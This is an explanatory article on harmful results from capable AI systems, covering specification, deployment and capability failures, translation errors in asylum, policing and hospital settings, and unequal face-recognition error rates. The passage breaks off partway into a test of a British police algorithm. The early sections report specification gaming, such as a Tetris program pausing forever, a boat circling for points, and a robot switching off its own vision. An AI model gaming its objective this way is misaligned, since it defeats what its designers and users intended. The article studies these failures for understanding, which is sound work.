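# Harmful results from capable AI systems: translation, face recognition, healthcare and finance

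## What is meant by an unintelligent outcome from a capable system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do well at the task its makers measure and still produce results that a sensible person would call foolish or harmful. Documented cases come from four fields in particular. Translation programs usually have no information about who wrote a text or why. Face recognition programs compare a photograph with stored photographs and report the ones that look similar. In healthcare, hospitals and insurers use predictive programs to decide who gets extra care and whose treatment to pay for. In finance and consumer services, firms use programs to trade, lend, recommend or converse, and often judge them by results over seconds, days or weeks.

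A *capable system* is one that performs well on the task and the test its makers use to judge it. An *unintelligent outcome* is a harmful or senseless result from such a system that a person who knew the purpose and the circumstances would have avoided. "Unintelligent" describes only the result, not how clever the machine is. The definition excludes bad luck. A forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain has not necessarily made a mistake if it rains.

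### Models, objectives and tests

A *model* is a computer program that takes an input, such as a patient's records, and produces an output, such as a prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from a *system*, which combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window or a content filter, to make something people can use.

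*Training* is how a model learns from data. Developers feed it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to reduce its errors.

The *objective* is the quantity that a system's makers set it to raise or lower, such as the share of correct answers, points in a game or money saved. *Turning Lemons into Reflux*, a collection of AI mishaps from the American research organisation MITRE, includes a program whose objective was to win at Tetris. The program paused the game indefinitely just before the piece that would have made it lose.

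A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers cannot observe directly and so infer from observable data. Most useful objectives contain a proxy, and many proxies work well enough.

*Evaluation* means testing how a system performs, before or after its release. Developers commonly keep back part of their data during training and then check the model's answers against it, so the quality of the test depends on that data. MITRE describes a program that successfully identified cancerous skin lesions, but not in the way its makers had assumed. Only the photographs of cancerous lesions contained rulers, and the program relied on the rulers. "Capable" therefore always means capable on a particular test, which a system can pass without being able to do the task.

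### The chain from purpose to result

Several decisions, often made by different people, come between what people want and what a system brings about. A hypothetical hospital tool that decides who gets the few closely monitored beds illustrates these decisions in order.

| Link | What people settle there | The bed tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What they want | Beds go to the patients in most danger |
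| Target | The measurable quantity that stands for it | An emergency, such as a cardiac arrest, within 24 hours |
| Data | The examples to learn from | Three years of records from adult wards |
| Model | The program that links input to output | A program that turns a patient's readings into a risk score from 0 to 100 |
| Test | How to judge the model | Scores for patients outside the training data, set against what happened to them |
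| Operating settings | How output becomes a decision | Patients who score above 70 go to the front of the queue |
| People | Who acts on the output, and how | A nurse reads the list and can overrule it |

Translating a system's purpose into a measurable target deserves more attention than it gets. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) reports on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. The team's definition of its problem remained negotiable throughout, and its members rarely considered ethical questions explicitly when working it out. In hiring, for example, an employer may want "good" sales staff, perhaps personable ones, but have no measure of personability. Sales figures are easier to monitor, so the employer defines a good employee as one with high predicted sales.

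Testing can also fail to reveal an error in the choice of target. Suppose developers use arrests as a proxy for crime, and police arrest members of one group more readily than others for the same conduct. The training and test data both carry that distortion because the same process produced them. A high score then measures how well the model predicts arrests rather than crime. Passi and Barocas point out that when the labels in both sets are wrong in the same way, nobody can tell from the test when the model is making mistakes.

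A model may output a probability when its users need a yes or a no, so they have to choose a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, note that the people a system is used on may differ from those in its training and test data. They also note that whoever reads the output may act on it in ways the designers did not model, and give the example of a judge who receives a risk score for a defendant. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI, highlights a common change in use, in which a tool built to assist a decision ends up making it.

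The same symptom can have different causes, which need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. The problem is in her data, and the detector improves when she collects more pictures of women. A colleague has a model that rates women as less suitable job candidates, so he collects more data on women too, but nothing changes. The problem is in his model's target, which is how human assessors rated the candidates, and he has only collected more of the same ratings.

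### Four kinds of failure

In a *specification failure*, the makers told the system to pursue, or trained it to predict, something other than what they wanted. In a *deployment failure*, somebody gave the system a use, a setting or a place in a procedure for which it was unsuited. In a *capability failure*, the system could not do its task even as specified and under the intended conditions, usually because of the data or the model. In *misuse*, a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, and there may be no fault in how it was designed, built or deployed. Poor testing is seldom a separate cause of harm, but it lets the other faults go undetected.

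*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) distinguishes two older engineering terms. *Validation* checks whether a specification meets people's needs, and *verification* checks whether the system meets the specification. A system with a specification failure can still pass verification.

A specification failure would occur if a hospital's managers changed the bed tool's target to maximising the number of patients who pass through the monitored beds each month. The tool would predict lengths of stay accurately and fill the beds with people who will leave soon. The sickest patients, who stay longest, would wait in the corridor.

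A second hospital keeps the original target, and the tool works well on its adult wards. The managers then install it on the children's ward, where it ranks healthy toddlers above a sick teenager because young children's hearts normally beat faster than adults'. This is a deployment failure. It would also be a deployment failure if the hospital kept the tool on the adult wards but forbade nurses to overrule it, when its makers had designed it to aid nurses' judgement.

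A hospital tool may predict the right target and be used in the right ward, yet rank patients little better than chance because half the readings are missing from the records. This is a failure of capability, and an honest test would have exposed it before any patient was harmed. If the tool works well but a clerk with a grudge enters normal readings for one patient to keep him out of a bed, the harm comes from misuse.

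The version with the changed target also shows when a gap between objective and purpose matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines *H(r)* as how well an allocation rule *r* serves the real purpose, and *S(r)* as its score on the objective. The two can differ in value and still select the same rules. This happens if *S(r) = aH(r) + b*, with *a* positive and both constants the same for every rule, because *H* and *S* then rank the rules in the same order. The specification has a consequential defect when at least one rule with the highest *S* is unacceptable by the human standard. Suppose that putting the sickest first prevents 20 emergencies a month and lets 60 patients through the ward, while putting quick recoverers first prevents 5 and lets 140 through. An objective that counts patients selects the second rule.

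Sienicki and Sienicki also calculate how much worse the outcome can be when the objective is slightly wrong. If *S* and *H* are on a common scale and never differ by more than *ε* for any rule, the objective's score can be at most *ε* too low for the best rule and at most *ε* too high for the selected rule. The selected rule therefore falls short of the best by no more than 2*ε*. For example, if the hospital's objective is off by at most 2 emergencies prevented, the selected rule prevents at most 4 fewer emergencies than the best one. The limit *ε* has to hold even for rules that nobody has tried, and an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the rules that optimisation reaches.

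*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, groups risks differently, partly by who, if anyone, intends harm. It defines misuse as harm that a user deliberately causes against the developer's intent, and a mistake as harm that the system causes without knowing it would. Shah and colleagues warn that their groups overlap and do not cover everything. The same is true of the four failures above. For example, a hospital could have two at once by installing the tool with the wrong target on its children's ward.

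A finding of specification failure also has to state whose purpose it takes as the standard. The *operator* of a system is the organisation that runs it and sets its aims, and its interests may differ from those of the people its decisions affect. Passi and Barocas discuss American colleges that use prediction to get the most out of their financial aid. A college can split a $20,000 scholarship for one needy student into four smaller awards that attract wealthier students. These students pay the rest of their fees, and the college collects an extra $240,000 over four years. The system has not failed if its purpose is to raise revenue for the college. It is not a case of misuse either, because nobody set out to hurt poorer applicants. Someone can call the target wrong only if they take the purpose to be admission on merit or help for those who need it.

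### Where the idea of specification failure comes from

The current use of the idea owes much to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper defines an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results", and it sorts accidents by where in the process things went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, which does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. The designer may have a way to judge results correctly, but one that takes too many resources to use often. Or the objective may be right, but the system acts badly because its data are poor or its model is too simple.

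"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision. A robot that is still learning might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, and one trained in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

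Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, reported a collection of about 60 real examples of behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, which they called *specification gaming*. In one experiment, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In a boat-racing game, designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues blamed the task descriptions, since the learning algorithms had done what they were designed to do.

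These were mostly simulations and games, with no staff or customers. The 2016 scheme covers a robot in an unfamiliar building but not an employee who misreads the robot's output. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original problems to systems in real use to find what the scheme did not adequately address. Deployment failure needs its own definition to cover gaps of this kind.

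A blunter objection is that blaming wrong objectives gives the technology too much credit. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) examined 283 cases from a public repository of AI incidents and concluded that many products on the market do not work. They argue that worrying about misspecified objectives assumes the industry can get its systems to carry out an objective in the first place. One of their cases is a formula that the state of Idaho built in 2011 to set limits on assistance for people with developmental disabilities. Its makers had to discard two-thirds of their records because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense. Cases like this are a good reason to check for capability failure before blaming the objective. The objection does not apply to the Lego arm or the boat, though, because both collected their reward very efficiently. Raji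 and colleagues also acknowledge that some products fail because their design was wrong for the task.

The four definitions are harder to apply to a system that has a correct objective but learns to pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes programs that did well in training and then, in new situations, competently pursued a goal nobody intended. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a program that was supposed to collect coins in a game could still get through unfamiliar levels but no longer pursued the coins. With models that only make predictions, it is difficult to tell lost skill from a wrong goal.

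The bed tool could go wrong in this way too. Suppose nearly every patient in the training records who later had an emergency had been attached to a monitor by nurses, and the model learned to rank patients by whether they had one. On a ward where every patient wears a monitor, its ranking is worthless. This is a capability failure if the makers built the tool for such wards, but a deployment failure if the hospital moved it there against their advice. The cause in both cases is what the model learned from the data.

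## Translation without context

The best machine translation programs write fluently in dozens of languages and score well on the tests their makers use. A fluent translation can still be wrong about who did something or to whom, because languages differ in what they require a writer to state. Turkish, for example, has a single pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she". The sentence *O bir doktor* does not specify the doctor's gender, so anyone translating it into English has to choose between "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor".

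Human translators resolve ambiguity using *context*, which here means everything outside a sentence that bears on how to translate it. Context includes the surrounding text, such as an earlier line that names the doctor as Ayşe. It also includes who is speaking to whom, since someone translating "you" into French needs to know whether two people are friends before choosing *tu* or *vous*. The situation matters too, because a "charge" is usually a fee in a shop and a criminal accusation in a police station. Translators also consider the stakes, meaning what happens to people if the translation is wrong. The stakes don't change what a sentence means, but translators use them to decide when to ask instead of guessing.

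### How a system fills in what the source leaves open

Most current translation systems are language models, programs that estimate which words are likely to come next in a text. To translate a sentence, the program splits it into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It then uses these tokens to calculate a probability for each token that could begin the translation. It adds one of the most likely tokens to the output, recalculates the probabilities for the next token, and repeats this until it produces an end-of-text marker.

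When the source text determines the wording, one candidate translation has nearly all the probability. *Doktor* becomes "doctor" almost every time. A source is *underspecified* when it allows several translations that differ in content. The probability then divides among the candidates, roughly in proportion to how often each appeared in similar training text. The program still outputs only one, and the reader cannot tell from it that there were others. The same happens with formality and ambiguous words. English "you" becomes *tu* or *vous* in French, whichever was more common in similar text, and a word with two senses is translated in its more common sense.

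Suppose that 70 per cent of the pronouns for doctors in the training text are "he", and that 70 per cent of the doctors in the texts to be translated are men. A program that always picks the most likely pronoun writes "he" every time. It is right about every man and wrong about every woman, which makes it 70 per cent accurate. The program turns a 70 per cent majority in the data into 100 per cent of the output, and it would do the same with a 51 per cent majority.

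The program could instead choose pronouns at random in the proportions of the data, using "he" seven times in ten. This would give the right share of women, but many individual pronouns would be wrong. Accuracy would be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. A developer who judges the system by its share of correct pronouns will therefore prefer the version that always uses "he", which is right 70 per cent of the time but wrong about every woman. Neither version can do better without information from outside the sentence. The remaining options are to show both translations, use "they", or ask the user.

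### Evidence on gender

Commercial systems have long shown this pattern. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a test in which Google Translate translated two Turkish sentences, both beginning with the gender-neutral pronoun *o*, as "She is a nurse. He is a doctor." It also describes a larger experiment by Prates, Avelar and Lamb, who wrote sentences about occupations in twelve gender-neutral languages and translated them into English with Google Translate. They found a strong tendency towards male defaults, especially in fields such as science and engineering.

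Newer systems still show gender bias. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, on translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender or gendered pronouns. All the systems translated 1,827 sentences that mention occupations into Spanish, and most also translated them into French. The study then compared the gender of each translated job title with figures from the Basque public employment service. Every system favoured masculine forms. Women make up 96.5 per cent of housekeepers, yet across the systems the masculine form appeared more than 20 times as often as the share of men in the job would predict. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems translated mostly in the feminine.

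The 70 per cent example does not fully explain this, because a program that followed the majority in each job would make housekeepers female. The systems' choices did correlate with the employment figures, moderately for GPT-5 (0.49 in Spanish, where 1 would be a perfect match) and weakly for Claude Sonnet 4 (0.19). But they also tended towards the masculine in general, which Murillo and colleagues attribute to its being the grammatical default in Spanish and French and so more frequent in the training data. A Spanish masculine noun can refer to a person of unknown sex, so some of these outputs are ordinary grammar rather than mistakes about anyone, though this is a weaker defence when the text is about one particular housekeeper.

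A translation program may also fail to use information that it has. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, tested this with pairs of English sentences that differ in one pronoun. In one pair, an analyst consults a librarian because "she" or "he" knows a lot about books. Italian needs *la bibliotecaria* for the first and *il bibliotecario* for the second, and a model earned credit only if it got both right. Llama 2, a general-purpose model, did so for 13.1 per cent of pairs. A related model given further training on translation instructions did so for 36.7 per cent. It was more accurate than Llama 2 on women (52.0 per cent, compared with 23.3) but less accurate on men (72.9 per cent, compared with 80.8).

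These models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems. The test's distinction between capability failures and missing context is still useful. Better training can reduce capability failures, such as an Italian translation that ignores a "she" in the source, but it can't enable a model to identify Ayşe from a text that doesn't mention her.

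### Sentences and documents

For many years translation systems worked on one sentence at a time. Evaluators also showed raters single sentences, in random order, because whole documents cost far more to assess. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported, based on sentence-level ratings, that their system had reached parity with professional translators on Chinese-to-English news, meaning that raters' scores for the two did not differ significantly.

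Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, retested the same translations. They hired professional translators to choose the better of a human and a machine translation, sometimes of a single sentence and sometimes of a whole article. Some raters judged which version better expressed the meaning of the Chinese. For single sentences, they had no significant preference, choosing the human version in 86 of the 189 judgements that were not ties. For whole articles, they significantly preferred the human version, choosing it in 104 of 178 such judgements, and the share of all judgements that favoured the machine fell from 50 to 37 per cent. Other raters saw only the English and judged which version read better. They preferred the human translation for both sentences and articles, but more strongly for articles.

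One article was about a new app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". Within six sentences, the machine translation called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these names has little reason to object, but a reader of the article would think there were three apps.

The experiment was small, with four raters for meaning and four for style, and the raters agreed only modestly. The main result is still hard to dismiss, because the machine system translated each sentence separately and could have kept a name consistent only by chance. The system and the test both ignored the surrounding sentences, so the test had the same weakness as using arrest records to check a model trained on arrest records.

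### Translation quality in 2025 and 2026

Language models can now take in a long document at once, and the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual competition, now supplies whole documents. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems on texts they had chosen to be difficult. Professional annotators marked the errors. The human translation was in the top-ranked group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other systems in 14 of them.

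In 2018, document-level testing showed that machine translation was worse than human translation, but this no longer holds for most of the language pairs tested. The range of errors has narrowed too, though Kocmi and colleagues report that the best systems still had trouble with non-standard input, specialist terms, and gender in particular language pairs. According to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the 2026 conference included a further test set on male defaults in Turkish-to-English translation.

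Comparisons with human translators depend partly on which human translation serves as the standard. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks the 2026 entries with an automatic judge. Machine translations corrected by a person came first, and translations that people wrote from scratch ranked in the middle. Correction may produce a more polished text. The paper also allows that an automatic judge may score translations more leniently when they stay close to the structure of the source, and may penalise a human translator's freer choices.

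A longer document supplies more of the surrounding text, but it includes the speaker, the situation and the stakes only if somebody writes them down. The competition has begun to provide such information, and the organisers' page from WMT (2026) describes instructions that accompany the text, for example to use a formal or an informal voice. A system that follows these instructions doesn't have to guess the formality, but it relies on a person who knows the right choice to supply it.

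Results for *low-resource languages*, those with little text to train on, have improved quickly but unevenly. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent on its own translation models, gives scores out of 100 for many systems, and the table shows a selection. The minority-language column covers translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese.

| System | English and 32 widely supported languages* | English and 64 lower-resource languages | Mandarin and minority languages |
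|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 92.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 90.6 |
| Hy-MT3 (30B) | 94.8 | 92.7 | 83.9 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 93.2 | 85.8 | 50.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 4 (E2B) | 84.9 | 59.1 | 26.8 |

*Excluding translation between English and Chinese.

The strongest models translate rarer languages almost as well as common ones, but cheaper and older models translate them much worse. Someone who finds a free tool excellent in Spanish and then relies on it for Uyghur will be badly misled.

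The absolute scores are somewhat uncertain because other AI models assigned them, and a second automatic method gave GPT-6.1 Sol only 71.8 on the minority languages. Systems with high benchmark scores can also make frequent errors in use. Tencent's previous model scored 92.1 in the first column, but when the company analysed 5,000 of its translations of real-world material, 56 per cent contained at least one accuracy problem and 21 per cent left something out or added something. Many of these errors may have been trivial. The new version cut the share with omissions or additions by 74 per cent, which would reduce it to about 5 or 6 per cent.

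### Police and asylum cases

In October 2017, a Palestinian man who worked in Beitar Ilit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, posted a Facebook photo of himself leaning against a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Israeli police arrested him. Officers had relied on an automatic translation and believed he was planning an attack, according to Magid's *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (2017). The newspaper Haaretz, quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, reported that Facebook's software had translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Police confirmed that they had arrested the man by mistake and released him, but would neither confirm nor deny the newspaper's details, according to Inquirer Technology's *Mistranslated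 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

It is not clear how the software turned a greeting into a threat, and Language Log, a blog by linguists, called the published explanation puzzling. The mistranslation alone would have done little harm. Facebook offers translation so that people can read one another's posts, and a friend who saw "hurt them" under a cheerful photograph from a building site would probably have laughed or asked about it. The officers had the same photograph but treated the translated caption as evidence. A colleague who read Arabic could have corrected the translation in seconds.

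A US court refused a Pashto-speaking refugee's asylum claim because of a mistranslated pronoun, according to a 2023 article from the news site Rest of World in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. She had said in interviews that she went through a certain event alone, but her written statement seemed to place other people with her. Mirkhail, a translator from the volunteer network Respond Crisis Translation, later reviewed the papers and found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we" in the statement.

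The sentence with "we" was normal English, so a judge who read only the English could not see the error. Asylum courts also look for inconsistencies, because they often have little else to help them judge whether an applicant is telling the truth. A holidaymaker would never notice this one-word error, but in the asylum procedure it became a reason to disbelieve her. A human interpreter who heard "we" after "alone" could have asked who else was there.

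It is hard to say how common such cases are. Context, a news service, reported in 2023 that one translator in the Respond Crisis Translation network estimated that 40 per cent of his Afghan asylum cases had machine translation problems. The estimate covers only his own caseload, and he presumably saw cases because they had gone wrong. The network also has an interest, since it complains in *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* that the tools cost translators their jobs. But nobody outside government can supply a better figure. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American think-tank, told Context that the extent of official use was unclear because the authorities disclose so little.

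Respond Crisis Translation says that for-profit government contractors and aid organisations increasingly rely on machine translation tools. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think-tank, describes people who went through court proceedings with machine translation and no human interpreter, and who may not have understood their rights or the outcome. It adds that software does not detect distress, confusion or hesitation, which asylum interviewers often treat as central.

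The strong competition results do not cover these cases. The 2025 round tested translation only from Czech, English or Japanese, and never into English. An asylum statement in Pashto has to be translated into English, and the competition did not include Pashto. Judging by the Tencent scores, the best models of late 2026 would probably translate such a statement far better than whatever tool the refugee's helpers had, but a contractor who wants to save money may not be using the best model.

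### Hospital discharge instructions

Translation errors are better measured in medicine, because researchers can take a fixed set of patient instructions and count the mistakes. When an American emergency department sends a patient home, staff write instructions about drugs, warning signs and follow-up visits. Hospitals usually have telephone interpreters but often have nobody to translate written instructions, so some staff paste the text into Google Translate.

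Khoong and colleagues (2019) had professional translators check such translations in Spanish and Chinese. They judged 8 per cent of the Spanish translations inaccurate and 2 per cent potentially harmful, compared with 19 and 8 per cent of the Chinese ones. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 common instructions in seven languages. Its raters, 20 bilingual volunteers with no medical or linguistic training, explained in English what each translation told them to do.

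| Language | Meaning kept | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94% | 87–98% |
| Tagalog | 90% | 80–96% |
| Korean | 82.5% | 67–93% |
| Chinese | 81.7% | 70–91% |
| Vietnamese | 77.5% | 62–89% |
| Farsi | 67.5% | 51–81% |
| Armenian | 55% | 38–71% |

The intervals are wide because most languages had only two or three raters. Even so, the results for Spanish and Armenian clearly differ, and those for Spanish and Chinese almost match the professional translators' results. Taira and colleagues think they may have overestimated accuracy, since their volunteers had lived in the United States for 23 years on average and all read English. A patient who reads only Armenian could not work out a garbled sentence by guessing the original English.

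The strangest error was in an Armenian translation, which told patients they could take an "anti-tank missile" for pain where the English said over-the-counter ibuprofen. No patient will act on that. A Chinese translation made a more dangerous error by turning Coumadin, a brand of blood thinner, into "soybean". The English told a patient whose Coumadin level was too high to stop taking the drug. The Chinese told the patient to stop taking soybean, which sounds like advice about diet, and anyone who followed it would have kept taking Coumadin.

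A more recent comparison had more favourable results. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate to translate four sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional medical translators, who did not know which tool had produced each translation, found a total of five potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google Translate and none from ChatGPT-4. Several involved abbreviations, which doctors use freely but many patients do not understand.

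The absence of harmful errors is encouraging, but the sample was small, with four sets of instructions in three languages making 12 translations. If the translations count as independent trials, a tool that made a harmful error in a fifth of its translations would still have about a 7 per cent chance of making none in 12. The tools also date from September 2024, so current models may well be safer than this study could show.

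### The alternative of no translation

Defenders of machine translation point out that critics compare it with a professional translator, whom most people will never get. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 per cent of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language. The US Department of Homeland Security has promised a human translator to immigration applicants who speak little English but does not always supply one, according to *Machine Translation at the Border*, a summary of reporting by The Guardian.

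For patients this is a strong reply. Someone who reads Spanish and no English learns nothing from an English sheet, so a translation that keeps the meaning 94 per cent of the time is very likely better. The case is much weaker at 55 per cent, because a patient with an English sheet knows they have not understood it and may ask a relative or ring the hospital, while a patient with a fluent but wrong translation has no reason to ask. Neither Taira and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues followed real patients home, so their figures don't show whether people with machine translations fared better than people with none.

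The reply does not fit the West Bank arrest. The post was not so urgent that officers couldn't wait for someone who read Arabic, and without a machine translation they would have had to find such a person. In asylum cases, whether the reply fits depends on who carries the risk. The contractor or agency saves the translator's fee, while the applicant, who cannot read the English, may be deported over an error in it. One of the translators' representatives told Context that contractors and aid groups had "an immense amount of incentive to cut costs". A shortage of interpreters may justify a machine draft, but it is a poor reason to hold the draft's inconsistencies against applicants without first reading the statement back to them in their own language.

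American rules, as Wu and colleagues describe them, require a qualified human translator to review machine translations used in medicine. That is practical for a leaflet that a hospital will hand out many times, but much less so for a note to one patient in the middle of the night. Khoong and colleagues would let staff hand over a machine translation alongside the English, with a warning that the translation may contain mistakes. Taira and colleagues would give the patient the instructions in English, have a telephone interpreter go through them aloud, and ask the patient to repeat them back before leaving.

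## Unequal error rates in face recognition

In Tencent's comparison, the cheaper translation models did well in common languages and badly in minority ones, a difference that a single average would have hidden. Face recognition programs can likewise work better for some groups of people than for others. An *error-rate disparity* is a difference between groups in how often a system makes mistakes about them. It can be large even when the system is right about nearly everyone, because most of the errors can fall on a small group.

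### How a face search works

Suppose police have a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and want to know whether they already hold a photograph of that person. Their picture is the *probe image*, and the stored photographs are the *reference database*. The software finds the face in the probe image, and a neural network converts it into a list of numbers called a *template*. The network has learned from many labelled photographs to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person, including people it has never processed before. The software then compares the probe's template with those of the stored photographs and gives each pair a *similarity score*.

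Developers choose the scale of their software's similarity scores, so 0.9 may be a high score in one product while another's scores run into the thousands. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition software, warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that a similarity score is not a probability. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same person.

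The operator can set a *face-match threshold*, the score above which the software reports a possible match. The reported photographs, ranked from the highest score down, form the *candidate list*. Without a threshold, the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, even when the right person is not in the database. Someone then has to check and reject all 50.

A search is *mated* if the person in the probe image is in the reference database and *non-mated* if not. Two rates describe how well the system does:

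- The *true positive identification rate* is the share of mated searches that return the right person.
- The *false positive identification rate* is the share of non-mated searches that still return a candidate.

If 1,000 mated searches return the right person 990 times, the true positive identification rate is 99 per cent. If 1,000 non-mated searches return somebody 27 times, the false positive identification rate is 2.7 per cent. A higher threshold tends to lower both rates.

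Operators normally use one threshold for everybody because the software usually cannot adjust it to the person in the picture. If photographs of two different women tend to get higher scores than photographs of two different men, a single threshold will produce more false matches among women.

### Gender Shades and the first NIST study

Much of the public concern about these disparities stems from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

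These programs sorted each photograph into one of two gender categories. They did not perform face recognition, which involves comparing two photographs to identify someone. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report for NIST, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complain that people widely cited studies of gender classifiers as proof that face recognition was inaccurate, although the studies had not tested it. They set out to measure whether recognition had similar problems.

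In a 2019 study, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Most of the algorithms had different error rates for different demographic groups. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

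In the high-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Among American mugshots, they were most common for American Indians. In one-to-one comparisons, which check whether two photographs show the same person, women had two to five times as many false matches as men. Children and the elderly had more false matches than middle-aged adults. Price's (2019) summary, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, reports higher rates of false positives for African American women in searches of a database of 1.6 million FBI mugshots.

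Grother and colleagues also criticise how academic studies had measured disparities. Many studies adjusted the threshold for each group until all groups had the same rate of false matches, then compared their rates of missed matches. This removes the larger disparity, which is in false matches, from the results. Real systems use one threshold for all groups, so a fair test has to do the same and report both kinds of error for each group.

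Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives between demographic groups in search algorithms from several developers, including the French company Idemia. NIST added that the most equitable search algorithms also ranked among the most accurate.

### NIST's current results

The best algorithms are now very capable. In the talk *Face Recognition* (June 2026), Grother described adding his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searching for it with ten algorithms. They ranked it first, with a high score, both when given a photograph of him in full profile and when given one taken 17 years after the portrait. He expects a recent leading algorithm to succeed every time if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old and the photograph used for the search is reasonably good.

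The remaining errors are still uneven across groups. NIST now tests searches with eight groups, women and men from four regions of the world. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women who aren't in the database returns a false candidate. At that threshold, one algorithm in Grother's talk returned a false candidate in 1 of every 16 such searches for East Asian women.

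In an even larger example from NIST, one algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than 3 times that of Eastern European women. A buyer who knows only that modern face recognition is accurate cannot tell how much a particular algorithm's false positive rate varies between groups.

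The factors of 200 and 19 partly depend on how many women from each group were in the database. It held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and each additional person who looks similar adds another chance of a false match. Dividing each group's rate by the number of women from that group in the database reduces the East Asian factor from 200 to about 60 and raises the West African factor from 19 to about 50. So the algorithm had about as much difficulty telling East Asian women apart from each other as it did West African women, although the raw rates differed tenfold.

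### The test of the British police algorithm

The most detailed public figures for a system in police use come from Britain. Police forces there run around 25,000 searches a month on about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They use software from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's national measurement institute, tested that software and reported the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

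The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, including 111 Black, 98 Asian and 168 white people. Each volunteer had a custody-style portrait and several less formal pictures, such as selfies and phone photographs taken indoors and outdoors. The testers used about 180,000 real custody photographs as the reference database, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of these three ethnic groups. They then ran 3,513 mated searches, with the volunteer's portrait in the database, and 3,914 non-mated searches, with the portrait left out.

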